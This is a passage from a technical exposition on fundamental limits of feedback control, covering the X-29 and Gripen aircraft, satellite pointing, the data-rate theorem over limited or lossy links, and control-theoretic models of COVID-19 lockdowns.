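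Stein defines the available bandwidth, Ω, as the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves nearly as designed. Above Ω, the designer can only ensure that the response fades quickly, which brings S close to 1. With a digital controller, the frequency range is finite even in theory, because Bode's integral stops at half the sampling frequency, as Emami-Naeini and de Roover show.

The amplification therefore has to fit between 0 and Ω. Spreading it evenly gives the lowest possible peak:

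Ω·ln S = πp, and so S = e^(πp/Ω).

This formula has the same form as the minimum noise amplification e^(pτ) for a delayed reaction, with π/Ω in place of the delay τ. Stein estimates that a person balancing a stick has an available bandwidth Ω of 10 to 15 radians per second, so π/Ω is between 0.21 and 0.31 seconds, which is close to measured human reaction delays. The two formulas limit different quantities, but they give similar estimates of how difficult short sticks are to balance.

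A high sensitivity also means that the loop is close to oscillating out of control. Engineers often measure the remaining safety as a phase margin φ. This is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate, at the frequency where the correction is as large as the deviation that caused it, before an oscillation sustains itself. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so a phase margin of 45 degrees, the usual military requirement for aircraft, allows an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle. At that frequency,

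S = 1/(2·sin(φ/2)),

which is 1.31 for a margin of 45 degrees. If the amplification is spread evenly, e^(πp/Ω) must not exceed 1.31, so Ω must be at least πp/ln 1.31, or about 12p. Stein's rule of thumb is at least 10p.

| Ω divided by p | Lowest even sensitivity | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 | 20° |
| 5 | 1.87 | 31° |
| 6.7 | 1.60 | 36° |
| 10 | 1.37 | 43° |
| 12 | 1.30 | 45° |
| 20 | 1.17 | 51° |

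A controller can have a phase margin of 45 degrees with less bandwidth if the sensitivity S is lower at the frequency where the margin is measured than elsewhere. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, stresses that a peak sensitivity below 1.31 guarantees the margin but is not necessary for it. Even with that margin, a controller with a higher peak is less safe, because a smaller combined error in the strength and timing of its response can make the loop unstable.

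### What happened with the X-29

Stein estimated the frequency up to which each part of the X-29's control loop was reliable. The sensors were reliable up to about 120 radians per second, the airflow up to 100 and the hydraulic actuators up to 70. The flight computers, which ran 80 times a second, could pass signals accurately up to 30 or 40. The fuselage began to bend at about 40. He therefore took 40 radians per second as the available bandwidth, which is 6.7 times the growth rate instead of 12 times.

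The designers also wanted feedback to reduce slow disturbances, which makes the peak higher. Suppose that S rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ and then stays level up to Ω. Bode's integral then gives

peak S = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ω).

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40, the peak is about 1.7, and Stein gives 1.75. He worked out a realistic loop of this shape, and its largest phase margin was 35 degrees. Lowering the peak to 1.31 would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had.

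Several design teams worked on the problem without making this calculation. Their software computed a controller from a list of priorities but did not show them that the aircraft itself was the obstacle. In the spoken lecture, which Grauer quotes, Stein recalls that they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. None found a controller with the required margins, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. Its margins in flight closely matched Stein's calculation.

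The X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident, even though its phase margin was smaller than the rules required. A phase margin is a reserve against errors in the engineers' model of the aircraft.

The X-29 could not fly without a working controller. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, so the aircraft carried three digital computers and three analogue backups. If one digital computer failed, the other two took over, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system. NASA considered the risk of total failure equal to that of a mechanical failure in a conventional aircraft. Because a shared design error could make identical computers fail together, the backups used different electronics and simpler control laws.

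### How firm is the 40 radians per second?

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, checked Stein's analysis against detailed models of the X-29. He agrees that 40 radians per second was a reasonable value, but attributes the limit mainly to the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second. The structure did not begin to bend until about 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough.

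In one of his models, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Adding the pitch sensor and the filters for structural vibration lowered it to 16. The X-29's designers also added lead compensation, which offsets some of the lag by responding to how fast a signal is changing. This raised the bandwidth to 40. In all three cases, the integral of ln S was 9.587, which is π times the growth rate of 3.05 in that flight condition.

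A controller can change the frequency range over which the amplification is spread, though not Bode's total. Stein treated this range, Ω, as fixed by the hardware, but it also depends on the controller. The peak he calculated for the X-29 is therefore an estimate, not a fundamental limit.

Grauer also examined the X-59, an aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its growth rate is at most about 3.1 per second, roughly half that of the X-29, but its structure begins to bend at about 33 radians per second, so controlling it is not much easier. As with the X-29, engineers had to accept margins below the usual military ones. Predictions from the hardware alone were too optimistic, and Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

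Engineers have to change the aircraft to gain more than a better controller can offer. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared missile-like vehicles with the same actuators and delays. When the instability's growth rate rose from 7.3 to 12.9 per second, the peak sensitivity rose from 2.34 to 2.88, and stabilising the vehicle left the designer almost no freedom to do anything else. They recommend faster sampling, faster actuators and closer control of the centre of gravity's position.

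### Pointing a satellite with less feedback

Bode's integral also affects stable systems. Satellites often turn using reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite turns the other way. Friction in the wheel disturbs this motion, and feedback can counter the disturbance. Ruth and colleagues studied a typical wheel controller and varied its bandwidth, the highest frequency at which it responds strongly.

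| Bandwidth compared with the design value | Peak sensitivity | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 61.3° |
| 75% | 1.58 | 52.5° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 43.6° |
| 125% | 2.43 | 34.8° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 26.0° |

The controllers with more bandwidth reduced slow disturbances better but amplified those between about 1 and 2 radians per second. In a simulation that mixed slow, medium and fast disturbances, the controller with the lowest bandwidth let through the least, although engineers commonly choose the highest bandwidth that leaves acceptable margins.

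The same thing happened with SORCE, a satellite that measured the Sun's radiation. Its engineers first chose a high bandwidth with normal safety margins, but the star-tracking cameras that SORCE used to find its direction produced noise at frequencies where feedback amplified it. Halving the bandwidth made the pointing much more accurate in a detailed simulation, and SORCE met its scientific requirements with the reduced bandwidth. For NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope, engineers chose a weaker controller because a stronger one would have amplified the satellite's strong disturbances near 0.1 cycles per second.

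The best controller therefore depends on the disturbances. If most of them are slow, a higher bandwidth helps. An agent that knows the frequencies at which disturbances are weak can put the amplification there.

### When the control surfaces reach their limits

So far, the controller has been able to make corrections as large as necessary. Real control surfaces have a limited range of motion. When a surface reaches its limit, engineers say the actuator saturates.

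Suppose that the deviation x follows

dx/dt = p·x + u,

where the correction u can be at most U in either direction. If x is greater than U/p, then p·x is greater than U. Even the strongest opposing correction leaves dx/dt positive, so the deviation keeps growing. No controller can recover from a deviation larger than U/p, however clever it is. Deviations smaller than this form the recoverable region.

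The region is smaller in practice. A steady gust of strength D in the same direction as the deviation offsets part of the correction and reduces the limit to (U − D)/p. A delay τ reduces it by a further factor of e^(pτ), because the deviation grows before the correction starts. Recovery takes longer near the limit. With full correction and a growth rate of 6 per second, a deviation at half the limit returns to zero in 0.12 seconds, while one at 99% of the limit takes 0.77 seconds. Another gust may arrive in that time.

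Control surfaces also have a maximum speed. If the correction starts at zero and can change by at most R per second, the controller can recover only from deviations smaller than R/p². Halving the growth rate p makes this limit four times as large. If the surface starts in a position that pushes the wrong way with strength u₀, the limit falls by u₀/p.

An oscillation makes these limits more dangerous, because the surface may be deflected the wrong way when it is needed. A surface that swings with amplitude A at frequency ω must move at a speed of up to A·ω. If it cannot move that fast, it falls behind the commands, and the extra lag reduces the phase margin. A loop that is stable for small movements can therefore become unstable for large ones. Stein simulated his X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the surfaces could move. The aircraft followed small commands stably, although with about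 100% overshoot. When he increased the command slightly beyond the point where the surfaces reached their top speed, the aircraft went out of control.

### The Gripen crash

On 2 February 1989, the first prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, crashed while landing at the end of its sixth flight. The pilot survived. According to Stein, the aircraft's instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, and it also had three digital channels with analogue backups. At the time of his lecture later that year, press reports said that the hardware had worked and blamed how the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. In his notes to the printed version, Stein confirms that unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators caused the crash.

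*The Gripen*, by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum, also describes the aircraft swinging violently from side to side as it came in to land. Investigators traced the problem to the software, and gusty winds contributed. FV-nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994) reports that a parliamentary commission found the Swedish government should have informed parliament more clearly about problems with the control system in the years before the crash. The evidence here for the part played by saturation comes from Stein's account.

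The side-to-side swinging suggests that the limit U/p is only part of the explanation. An aircraft whose centre of pressure is too far forward is unstable in the up-and-down motion of its nose, not from side to side. But lag from slow control surfaces can cause oscillations in any direction, even one in which the aircraft is otherwise stable.

The pilot can add to such an oscillation because he is a second controller with his own reaction delay. If the aircraft responds late, he may move the stick further, which requires still faster movement from control surfaces already at their limit. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) has a separate category for cases caused by limits on the position or speed of the surfaces. It also describes a "flying qualities cliff", in which large commands abruptly change how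 the aircraft responds. A pilot who has made only gentle movements may have no warning.

Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded. Stein points out that designers can avoid saturation by assuming a lower available bandwidth, but by Bode's integral, this raises the peak sensitivity. They can also restrict the pilot's commands so that the control surfaces never reach their limits, but this makes the aircraft less agile.

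### Do learned controllers face the same trade-off?

Bode's integral does not depend on how a controller was obtained. Neural networks have learned to fly racing drones faster than human champions, but winning a race does not show whether the integral limits them. Around steady flight, a trained network whose commands change smoothly responds almost linearly to small deviations, so the same trade-off applies to it. Its response to large deviations may be nonlinear, but it still cannot recover from one larger than U/p.

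In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested a related limit on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They hid the upper part of the pole from the camera, which raises the minimum noise amplification just as watching a low point on a stick does. They tested two types of controller. One learned by trial and error. For the other, they fitted a model to recorded motion and calculated the controller that minimised the worst-case amplification. When less of the pole was visible, both types needed more training data and performed worse.

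The researchers also compared cameras, and their network's error in estimating the pole's position was 0.03% of its range with a depth camera and 0.25% with an ordinary colour camera. Poor sensing did more harm when more of the pole was hidden, as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the view that learning does not remove limits of this kind, although it tested the effect of sensor noise on a simulated cart, not of disturbances on an aircraft.

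Learning from data can add another trade-off. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied controllers that estimate the state from camera images. They prove that an estimator tuned for the greatest accuracy on its training data tends to do poorly when the sensor's errors differ from those in training. More varied training data makes the estimator more reliable in new conditions but less accurate in familiar ones.

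Engineers could test a learned flight controller by adding small oscillations to its commands at one frequency after another and measuring how strongly the control loop amplifies them. Training might still produce a better controller than engineers would, for example one that compensates for slow actuators, as the X-29's designers did, or one that places the amplification at frequencies where gusts are weak.

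## Controlling an unstable machine over a limited data link

A remote controller may receive measurements over a link that carries only a limited number of bits per second. Under the data-rate theorem, no controller can stabilize an unstable machine if the link carries fewer than a minimum number of bits per second, which depends only on how fast the machine's deviations grow. This minimum is low, about 5.5 bits per second for balancing a metre-long stick, so late or lost messages often cause more trouble than messages with few bits.

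### The data-rate theorem

Suppose a sensor measures a machine's deviation x exactly at every step and sends the controller a message of R bits. The next deviation is again a·x + u + d, with growth factor a, correction u and disturbance d. Assume first that there is no disturbance and that the controller knows only that x lies in a range of width L.

- R bits allow 2^R different messages, so a message can divide the range into at most 2^R parts. At least one part has a width of L/2^R or more, and x may lie in it.
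- The machine's instability then multiplies the width of that part by a.
- The correction u moves the remaining range but cannot narrow it, because the controller has to apply the same u wherever in the range x lies.

In the worst case, the width after one step is therefore at least L·a/2^R. If 2^R is smaller than a, the width grows exponentially, and some possible deviations grow with it. If 2^R is larger than a, the sensor can divide the range into equal parts, and the controller can move the middle of the remaining part to zero at every step. Bringing the deviation under control thus requires

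R > log₂(a).

R can be an average over several steps. For a = 1.5, the minimum is 0.58 bits per step. Three bits every five steps are enough, because the range grows 7.6-fold in five steps and three bits divide it by 8.

Now add disturbances that can take any value in a range of width D. The width becomes a·L/2^R + D after each step, and it settles at

D/(1 − a/2^R).

For a = 3, one bit per step is too few to stabilize the machine. Two bits leave an uncertainty of 4D, and three bits leave 1.6D. Even with unlimited bits, an uncertainty of D remains, because the latest disturbance arrives after the measurement.

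Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example with a = 1.5 and disturbances between −0.5 and 0.5. The sensor sends one bit, which gives only the sign of the deviation, and the controller pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If the deviation starts at zero, it stays between −2 and 2 forever, a range of width 4, which matches the formula.

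The theorem applies only if disturbances can have any value in their range. If a is 4 and every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1, one bit per step is enough, although log₂(4) is 2. The bit reports which disturbance occurred, so the controller can calculate the deviation exactly.

Disturbances without an upper limit will eventually push the deviation outside the range that the messages cover. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain*, cite a proof by Nair and Evans that a fixed code then fails however many bits it uses. The code must instead be able to widen its range. In Kostina and colleagues' version, the sensor reserves one message to signal that the deviation is out of range. When the controller receives this message, it stops making corrections, and both sides widen the range at every step until it contains the deviation again. The method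 works even for some machines whose growth factor varies randomly.

### Delay on the link

If each message arrives one step late, the minimum number of bits stays the same, because the controller knows its own past corrections and can allow for them. But before the controller can respond, the uncertainty grows by another factor of a and one more disturbance adds to it. The table below gives the width of the remaining uncertainty for a = 3.

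| Bits per step | Message arrives at once | Message arrives one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 4D | 13D |
| 3 | 1.6D | 5.8D |
| 4 | 1.2D | 4.7D |
| unlimited | D | 4D |

Here, perfect measurements that arrive one step late are no better than two-bit messages that arrive at once. In *The Effect of Time Delay on the Average Data Rate and Performance*, Barforooshan, Derpich and colleagues (2018) studied linear machines with Gaussian disturbances. They also found, in a numerical example, that a longer delay raises the data rate needed for a given performance. For a constant delay, they designed simple linear codes that use at most 1.254 bits per measurement more than the theoretical minimum, so a better code could not save much.

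### Machines with several growing motions

A machine may have several independent components of motion, called modes, each with its own growth factor. Modes that die away by themselves need no bits. With two growing modes, the controller's uncertainty covers an area instead of a width. Each step multiplies this area by a₁·a₂, and a message still divides it into at most 2^R parts. The general theorem therefore requires

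R > log₂(a₁) + log₂(a₂) + …,

with one term for each unstable mode.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of this theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter and to Hespanha and colleagues, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. For a nonlinear machine, the same sum, calculated for small deviations from an equilibrium, gives the minimum data rate for holding the machine there. Bringing it back from any starting state is a separate problem.

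The theorem also assumes that the controller knows the growth factors. Suppose it knows only that a lies between 2.9 and 3.1. Even if it knows the deviation is exactly 10, the next deviation could be anywhere from 29 to 31 before correction, whereas a deviation of 0.1 adds almost no uncertainty. Kostina and colleagues describe a code by Okano and Ishii that accounts for this by dividing the range into unequal parts, widest near zero and narrower further out.

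### How few bits a stick needs

For a growth rate p and steps of length h, a is e^(ph), so the minimum is ph/ln 2 bits per step, or

p/ln 2 bits per second,

however long the steps are. A uniform stick one metre long has a growth rate of 3.8 per second, so balancing it in one direction requires 5.5 bits per second. The X-29, with a growth rate of 6 per second, needed 8.7.

A controller needs slightly more bits than this to hold the stick steady. With ten messages per second, the stick's growth factor is 1.47 per message. One-bit messages leave an uncertainty of 3.8D, where D is the range of the disturbances in a tenth of a second. Two-bit messages leave 1.6D and three-bit messages 1.2D. The uncertainty with a link of 30 bits per second is thus only about 22% larger than with perfect measurements at the same message rate. To do much better, the controller needs more frequent messages, so that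 smaller disturbances build up between them.

### How many bits people transmit by hand

In *Information Rate of Human Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, Lupu, Sun and Mao estimated how much information passes through a person who controls an unstable system. They had people balance a simulated pendulum with a joystick, recorded the joystick's speed 100 times a second, and estimated its entropy rate, which is the information per second in the movement that earlier movement did not determine. The minimum rates in the table follow from the formula p/ln 2.

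| Pendulum length | Minimum rate | Estimated human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.2 bits/s | 2.6 bits/s |
| 6 m | 2.3 bits/s | 4.7 bits/s |
| 3 m | 3.2 bits/s | slightly below 4.7 bits/s |

For the two longer pendulums, people produced about twice the minimum rate. With the 3 m pendulum, the minimum rose but the human rate did not, and people often dropped the pendulum before the one-minute trial ended. Lupu and colleagues suggest that faster movements are less accurate. When they delayed the response of the 20 m pendulum by up to a second, the estimated rate fell, probably because people relied more on prediction and moved more regularly.

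These estimates are rough. The method counts information produced by hand tremor, even though it has nothing to do with the pendulum. The short recordings from the 3 m pendulum made the estimate harder, and Lupu and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary. In a later paper, *Rate of Information Transmission in Human Manual Control of an Unstable System* (2013), they estimate the rate for manual control in one direction at 3 to 4 bits per second. People can exceed this rate. Nagy and colleagues' subjects balanced a 90 cm stick on a track, which requires at least 5.8 bits per second by the data-rate theorem.

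People also transmit more information when a task demands it. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. They counted only the movements that responded to new information, not those that people could have predicted. The information rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and rose as the target became less predictable. Earlier experiments with simple choices and aimed movements had suggested that people process information at a fixed rate.

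If people could use 12 bits per second for balancing, the data-rate theorem would allow them to balance a stick as short as 21 cm. But with a reaction delay of 0.23 seconds, delayed PD feedback cannot balance a stick shorter than 39 cm. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that delay and inaccurate perception limit human balancing before the data rate does.

### Links that lose messages

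Suppose that a link loses each message with probability q, independently of the others. When a message arrives, the controller learns the exact deviation and cancels it. When a message fails to arrive, the controller does nothing and the deviation grows by a factor of a. If the disturbances average zero and have a mean square of σ², the mean square deviation M changes in one step to

a²q·M + σ².

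It settles at σ²/(1 − a²q) if a²q is less than 1, and otherwise grows without limit. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) reports that for machines with several modes, the largest tolerable loss probability likewise depends on the product of the unstable growth factors.

Communication engineers usually rate a link by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably if the receiver can wait long enough. Sahai and Mitter use a lossy link to show that high capacity is not enough for control. In their example, a is 1.5 and the link loses half the messages (q = 0.5), but each message that arrives contains an exact number with infinitely many digits, so the link's capacity is infinite. The mean square deviation still grows without limit because a²q is 9/8, which is above 1. The average size of the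 deviation stays bounded because aq is 0.75, which is below 1.

Long runs of losses cause this. The probability that the link loses ten given messages in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and such a run multiplies the deviation by 58. If the largest recoverable deviation is about 1,000 times the normal one, 17 losses in a row exceed it. At 100 messages per second, a run of 17 occurs after about 44 minutes on average. If the link loses only a tenth of the messages, a²q is 0.225 and the average wait is about 35 million years. A bounded mean square can therefore make a crash extremely unlikely, but it does not rule one out.

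The same problem arises when the link has finite capacity. Let a be 1.5 again, and suppose that the link loses 30% of its one-bit messages. It delivers 0.7 bits per step on average, more than the 0.58 that the data-rate theorem requires. But the width of the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1.5 each step, and only a delivered message halves it. Its mean square is therefore multiplied by 2.25 × (0.3 + 0.7/4), or about 1.07, per step and grows without limit. With two-bit messages the factor falls to 0.77, provided that the sensor learns which messages arrived.

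Sending messages more often also helps. For the metre-long stick, a controller that receives a message every tenth of a second can tolerate losing up to 46% of them, and one that receives a message every hundredth of a second can tolerate losing up to 93%. These figures hold only if each message is lost independently of the others. Interference often ruins many messages in a row, and sending them more often then helps less.

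### Anytime capacity

If a controller decodes a message incorrectly and corrects the mistake d steps later, the resulting error has grown by a factor of a^d, and its square by a^(2d). To keep the mean square deviation bounded, the probability that a decoding mistake remains uncorrected for d steps must fall about as fast as a^(−2d).

Sahai and Mitter turned this requirement into a measure of a link's quality. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the bits sent so far. The probability that its estimates of the bits at least d steps old still contain an error must be at most K·2^(−αd), for some constant K and every d. The anytime capacity for a given α is the highest data rate at which this is possible. It is called "anytime" because the receiver may have to use any bit at any time, so the sender cannot choose a single delay in advance.

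A machine with growth factor a needs an anytime capacity of at least log₂(a) at α = 2·log₂(a). If a link loses each message independently with probability q, the probability of d losses in a row is q^d. This must fall faster than a^(−2d), which again gives a²q < 1. Keeping the mean fourth power of the deviation bounded requires α to be twice as large, so no single number describes how good a link is for control.

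To prove that this capacity is necessary, Sahai and Mitter show that anyone with a working controller could use it to send messages.

- The sender simulates the unstable machine and chooses its disturbances so that they spell out a message. Since growth multiplies the effect of every disturbance by a at each step, early bits eventually make a very large difference to where the machine would go without control.
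- The sender and the receiver each run a copy of the controller. To keep the simulated machine stable, the controller's corrections must cancel almost all of the disturbances' accumulated effect.
- The receiver adds up the effects of these corrections and reads the message from the total. A wrong early bit would mean a large deviation, which a good controller makes unlikely.

A link must be able to carry such messages to support the controller. Sahai and Mitter also prove that a link with enough anytime capacity is sufficient for control if the sensor can see what the controller received. On a link with Gaussian noise and limited power, the ordinary Shannon capacity correctly determines whether the machine can be controlled.

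Someone who only watches the machine needs much less from a link than someone controlling it. Suppose another controller already holds the machine steady, and an observer follows it over the link that loses half its messages. If the observer guesses zero whenever a message is lost, the mean square error stays at half the machine's mean square deviation. It stays there because the observer's wrong guesses don't affect the machine, whereas a controller's wrong guess becomes part of the next deviation.

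A machine with several unstable modes needs a separate reliable stream of messages for each mode, according to the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. The faster a mode grows, the more reliable its stream has to be, so an engineer can protect the data about the fastest-growing mode most strongly and save capacity on the rest.

### Bounds for every causal controller

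The data-rate theorem applies even to controllers that are nonlinear or change with time, such as a neural network that keeps learning, because its proof relies only on counting messages. Many classical bounds, including Bode's integral, assume a linear controller that does not change with time. Martins and Dahleh used information theory to derive limits similar to Bode's integral for a much wider range of controllers. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) uses the same approach to derive bounds for every causal controller, meaning every controller whose actions do not depend on the future.

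Their argument uses differential entropy, h, which measures in bits how widely a random quantity is spread. If the quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width D, h is log₂(D). Let e = u + d be the total push on the machine, where u is the controller's correction and d is the disturbance.

- The controller chooses u from measurements that depend only on the starting state and earlier disturbances. Anyone who knew all of these, and any random choices the controller makes, could calculate u.
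- Adding a known number to d shifts its possible values without bringing them closer together. For someone with this knowledge, e is therefore exactly as uncertain as d.
- Someone who knows less is on average at least as uncertain. So h(e) is at least h(d | past), the entropy of the new disturbance given all earlier ones.
- A quantity that never exceeds E in size has an entropy of at most log₂(2E). The largest possible push E is therefore at least ½·2^h(d | past).

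If each disturbance is independent and equally likely to take any value between −D/2 and D/2, the bound is D/2. This is also the largest push a disturbance can give without any correction, so no controller can reduce it. The argument does not require the machine to be linear.

For unstable linear machines, Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, obtain a higher bound from a result by Martins and colleagues. Any small difference in the starting state would grow by a factor of a at every step without control. To prevent this, the controller has to respond to the starting state ever more precisely, and the pushes must carry at least log₂(a) bits of information about it per step on average. This information adds to their entropy, so in the long run

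E ≥ ½·a₁·a₂·…·2^h(d | past),

with one factor for each unstable mode. For a = 3 and the same disturbances, the largest push is at least 1.5D, three times the bound for a stable machine.

This bound applies to the push, not the deviation. When the disturbance acts directly on x, the simpler argument also applies to the next deviation, a·x + u + d. The largest possible size of that deviation is then at least D/2, whatever the growth factor. For the measured output of a linear machine, Fang and Zhu's bound depends on hidden motions like the one that makes it hard to balance a stick while watching a low point on it.

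Barforooshan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a link's finite capacity adds a limit that differs from Bode's by an amount set by the link's information rate. In effect, the controller needs the first log₂(a) bits per step to keep the machine stable and can use only the rest to reduce disturbances.

Fang and Zhu's bound for unstable machines assumes that the machine is linear and does not change with time, that the controller keeps its mean square deviation bounded, and that the disturbances are independent of the starting state. The disturbances must also take values from a continuous range. If they are always +1 or −1, as in Sahai and Mitter's exception, their differential entropy is minus infinity and the bound falls to zero. Even when these conditions hold, a controller reaches the bound only if its pushes are spread evenly between −E and E and carry no more information about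 the past than keeping the machine stable requires, so the best achievable performance may be worse than the bound.

Learning can still help if the disturbances follow a pattern. Gusts that tend to resemble the previous gust have a lower h(d | past) than independent ones, and a controller that learns the pattern can cancel the predictable part. A sensor that measures a gust before it reaches the machine also helps, because the correction no longer depends only on past disturbances and the bound does not apply in this form.

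## Controlling an epidemic from late reports and uncertain measures

Health authorities receive far more data than the data-rate theorem requires, but their reports describe infections that began a week or more earlier. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows exponentially. If it doubles every 3 days and reports arrive 10 days late, the number grows about tenfold before the authorities can respond. They also do not know exactly how much a measure such as closing schools will reduce transmission.

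### A model of the first COVID-19 outbreaks

*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) treats the first wave of COVID-19 as a problem in control engineering. The core of its model tracks E, the number of people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, and I, the number who are infectious.

dE/dt = βI − εE

dI/dt = εE − γI

Each infectious person infects β others per day. On average, people become infectious 1/ε days after catching the virus (4 to 6 in his fits) and stop infecting others after another 1/γ days (about 3). The reproduction number R = β/γ is the average number of people one infectious person infects. The model assumes that almost everyone can still catch the virus, which was roughly true in early 2020.

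If both groups grow as e^(pt), the two equations combine into

(p + ε)·(p + γ) = ε·β.

The growth rate p is positive if R is above 1 and negative if R is below 1. Lockdowns and other measures work by reducing β.

Tests miss many infections. Casella estimates that the number of infectious people was two to three times the number who ever tested positive. As long as this ratio stays constant, reported cases still grow at the true rate. The delay in reporting cases matters more. Most people took a test only when they had serious symptoms, and laboratories could take a week or longer to report the result.

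Casella fitted the model to four outbreaks. The table lists his values, and the growth during the delay and the halving times calculated from them.

| Country | Doubling time just before lockdown took effect | Reporting delay | Growth during the delay | R after lockdown | Halving time after lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 days | 12 days | 6.9-fold | 0.64 | 13 days |
| Italy | 5.2 days | 9 days | 3.3-fold | 0.82 | 27 days |
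| France | 5.3 days | 12 days | 4.8-fold | 0.74 | 20 days |
| UK | 5.8 days | 10 days | 3.3-fold | 0.97 | about 200 days |

Infections doubled every 2.5 to 3.4 days at first. Growth slowed before lockdown even in China and France. According to Casella, the governments there had not yet imposed any measures, and he suggests that people may have become more careful of their own accord.

### Why suppression was feasible

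Under a suppression strategy, a government waits until cases reach a threshold, then imposes measures strict enough to bring R below 1 and keeps them in place. It does not need to know how far below 1 R will fall. Infections start to decline soon after the measures begin, although reported new cases keep rising until the reporting delay has passed. The delay makes the outbreak larger by some factor, but it cannot make the strategy unstable, because the government does not keep adjusting the measures in response to old reports.

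That factor can still overwhelm hospitals. People stay ill for about a month, so the number of active cases peaks long after new infections have begun to fall. In Casella's model, active cases peaked at 8 times the number reported at the start of lockdown in Italy, and at 10 times in France. Suppose a country has 5,000 intensive care beds and 4% of active cases need one, which was about the Italian share. Those beds can serve 125,000 active cases. If cases will still rise eightfold, the government has to act when reported active cases reach about 15,600.

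A delay in acting also takes longer to undo than it lasted, because infections fall more slowly than they rise. By the fitted values for Italy, a lockdown that began 5 days earlier would have started with about half as many infections. Under lockdown, infections took about 27 days to halve.

### Why holding cases at a chosen level was fragile

Under a mitigation strategy, the government lets the virus spread, but slowly enough for hospitals to cope. According to Casella, the UK followed this strategy until 16 March 2020 and Sweden until at least June. Mitigation requires a government to keep tightening and loosening its measures, and the delay interferes with each adjustment.

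Suppose infections double every 5 days under loose rules and halve every 5 days under strict ones, and the government switches whenever the reported number crosses 1,000. If reports are 10 days old, there are 4,000 infections when the report reaches 1,000. Strict rules bring infections down, but by the time the report has fallen back to 1,000, only 250 are left. Infections swing between 250 and 4,000 indefinitely. With a delay of 3 days, they would swing only between about 660 and 1,520.

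Finer adjustments could make the swings smaller, but the government would then need to know how strongly each adjustment works. Casella analysed linear controllers that keep their peak sensitivity below 2, which leaves some room for errors in this estimate. Using a design rule from Åström, he finds that pτ must be below 0.156, so infections may grow by at most 17% during the delay. With a delay of 10 days, infections must take at least 44 days to double. In the four outbreaks, this limit corresponds to an R below about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise it only to about 1.2. Just before lockdown took effect, the delays were 8 to 12 times too long for the observed growth, even without the 2 to 4 days that Casella allows for making and carrying out a decision.

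Casella's limit is not fundamental. He says he knows of no theorem that extends it to every possible policy, and the on-off policy above keeps infections within bounds despite violating it. When infections double every 5 days and the delay is 10 days, the e^(pτ) bound requires a linear controller to amplify errors at least fourfold, which is bad but doesn't make control impossible. A policy that violates Casella's limit has little room for mistakes, however. Bin and colleagues proposed alternating short lockdowns with periods of normal life, and in their simulations infections sometimes ran out of control when the model's parameters were uncertain. Casella thinks his limit may explain this.

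The four outbreaks support Casella's account of suppression better than his account of mitigation. After each lockdown, reported new cases kept rising for 9 to 12 days. They then fell in China, Italy and France and levelled off in the UK, where slightly weaker measures would have left R above 1. But Casella tuned the parameters by hand, did no detailed error analysis and had data only from the first wave. No government in the four cases spent months adjusting its measures to hold infections at a chosen level, so his conclusion about mitigation rests on the calculation.

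Evidence on the strength of individual measures was also poor. Casella cites a study of 11 European countries in which Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown reduced R by 50% on average, with a 95% interval from 10% to 80%. For school closures, the estimate was 20%, with an interval from 0% to 45%. Casella attributes these wide intervals to differences in social habits and in what "lockdown" meant in each country.

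### The uncertainty threshold

Uncertainty about the effect of an action can make control impossible even when reports arrive without delay. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) showed this in *The uncertainty threshold principle* for a system whose state is a single number.

Suppose that the deviation x grows by a known factor a at each step, and that an action of size u changes it by B·u. The effect B has mean b and standard deviation s, and chance draws it afresh at each step. A disturbance with mean zero and mean square σ² is added. The controller knows x exactly but has to choose u before it knows B. The mean square of the next deviation is then

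(a·x + b·u)² + s²·u² + σ².

The first term is the error that remains if the action has its average effect. The second comes from the variation in the effect and is larger for stronger actions. The sum is smallest for

u = −a·b·x/(b² + s²),

and its value is then

a²·x²·s²/(b² + s²) + σ².

At each step, the mean square deviation is therefore multiplied by at least a²s²/(b² + s²). It can stay bounded only if this factor is below 1, which means

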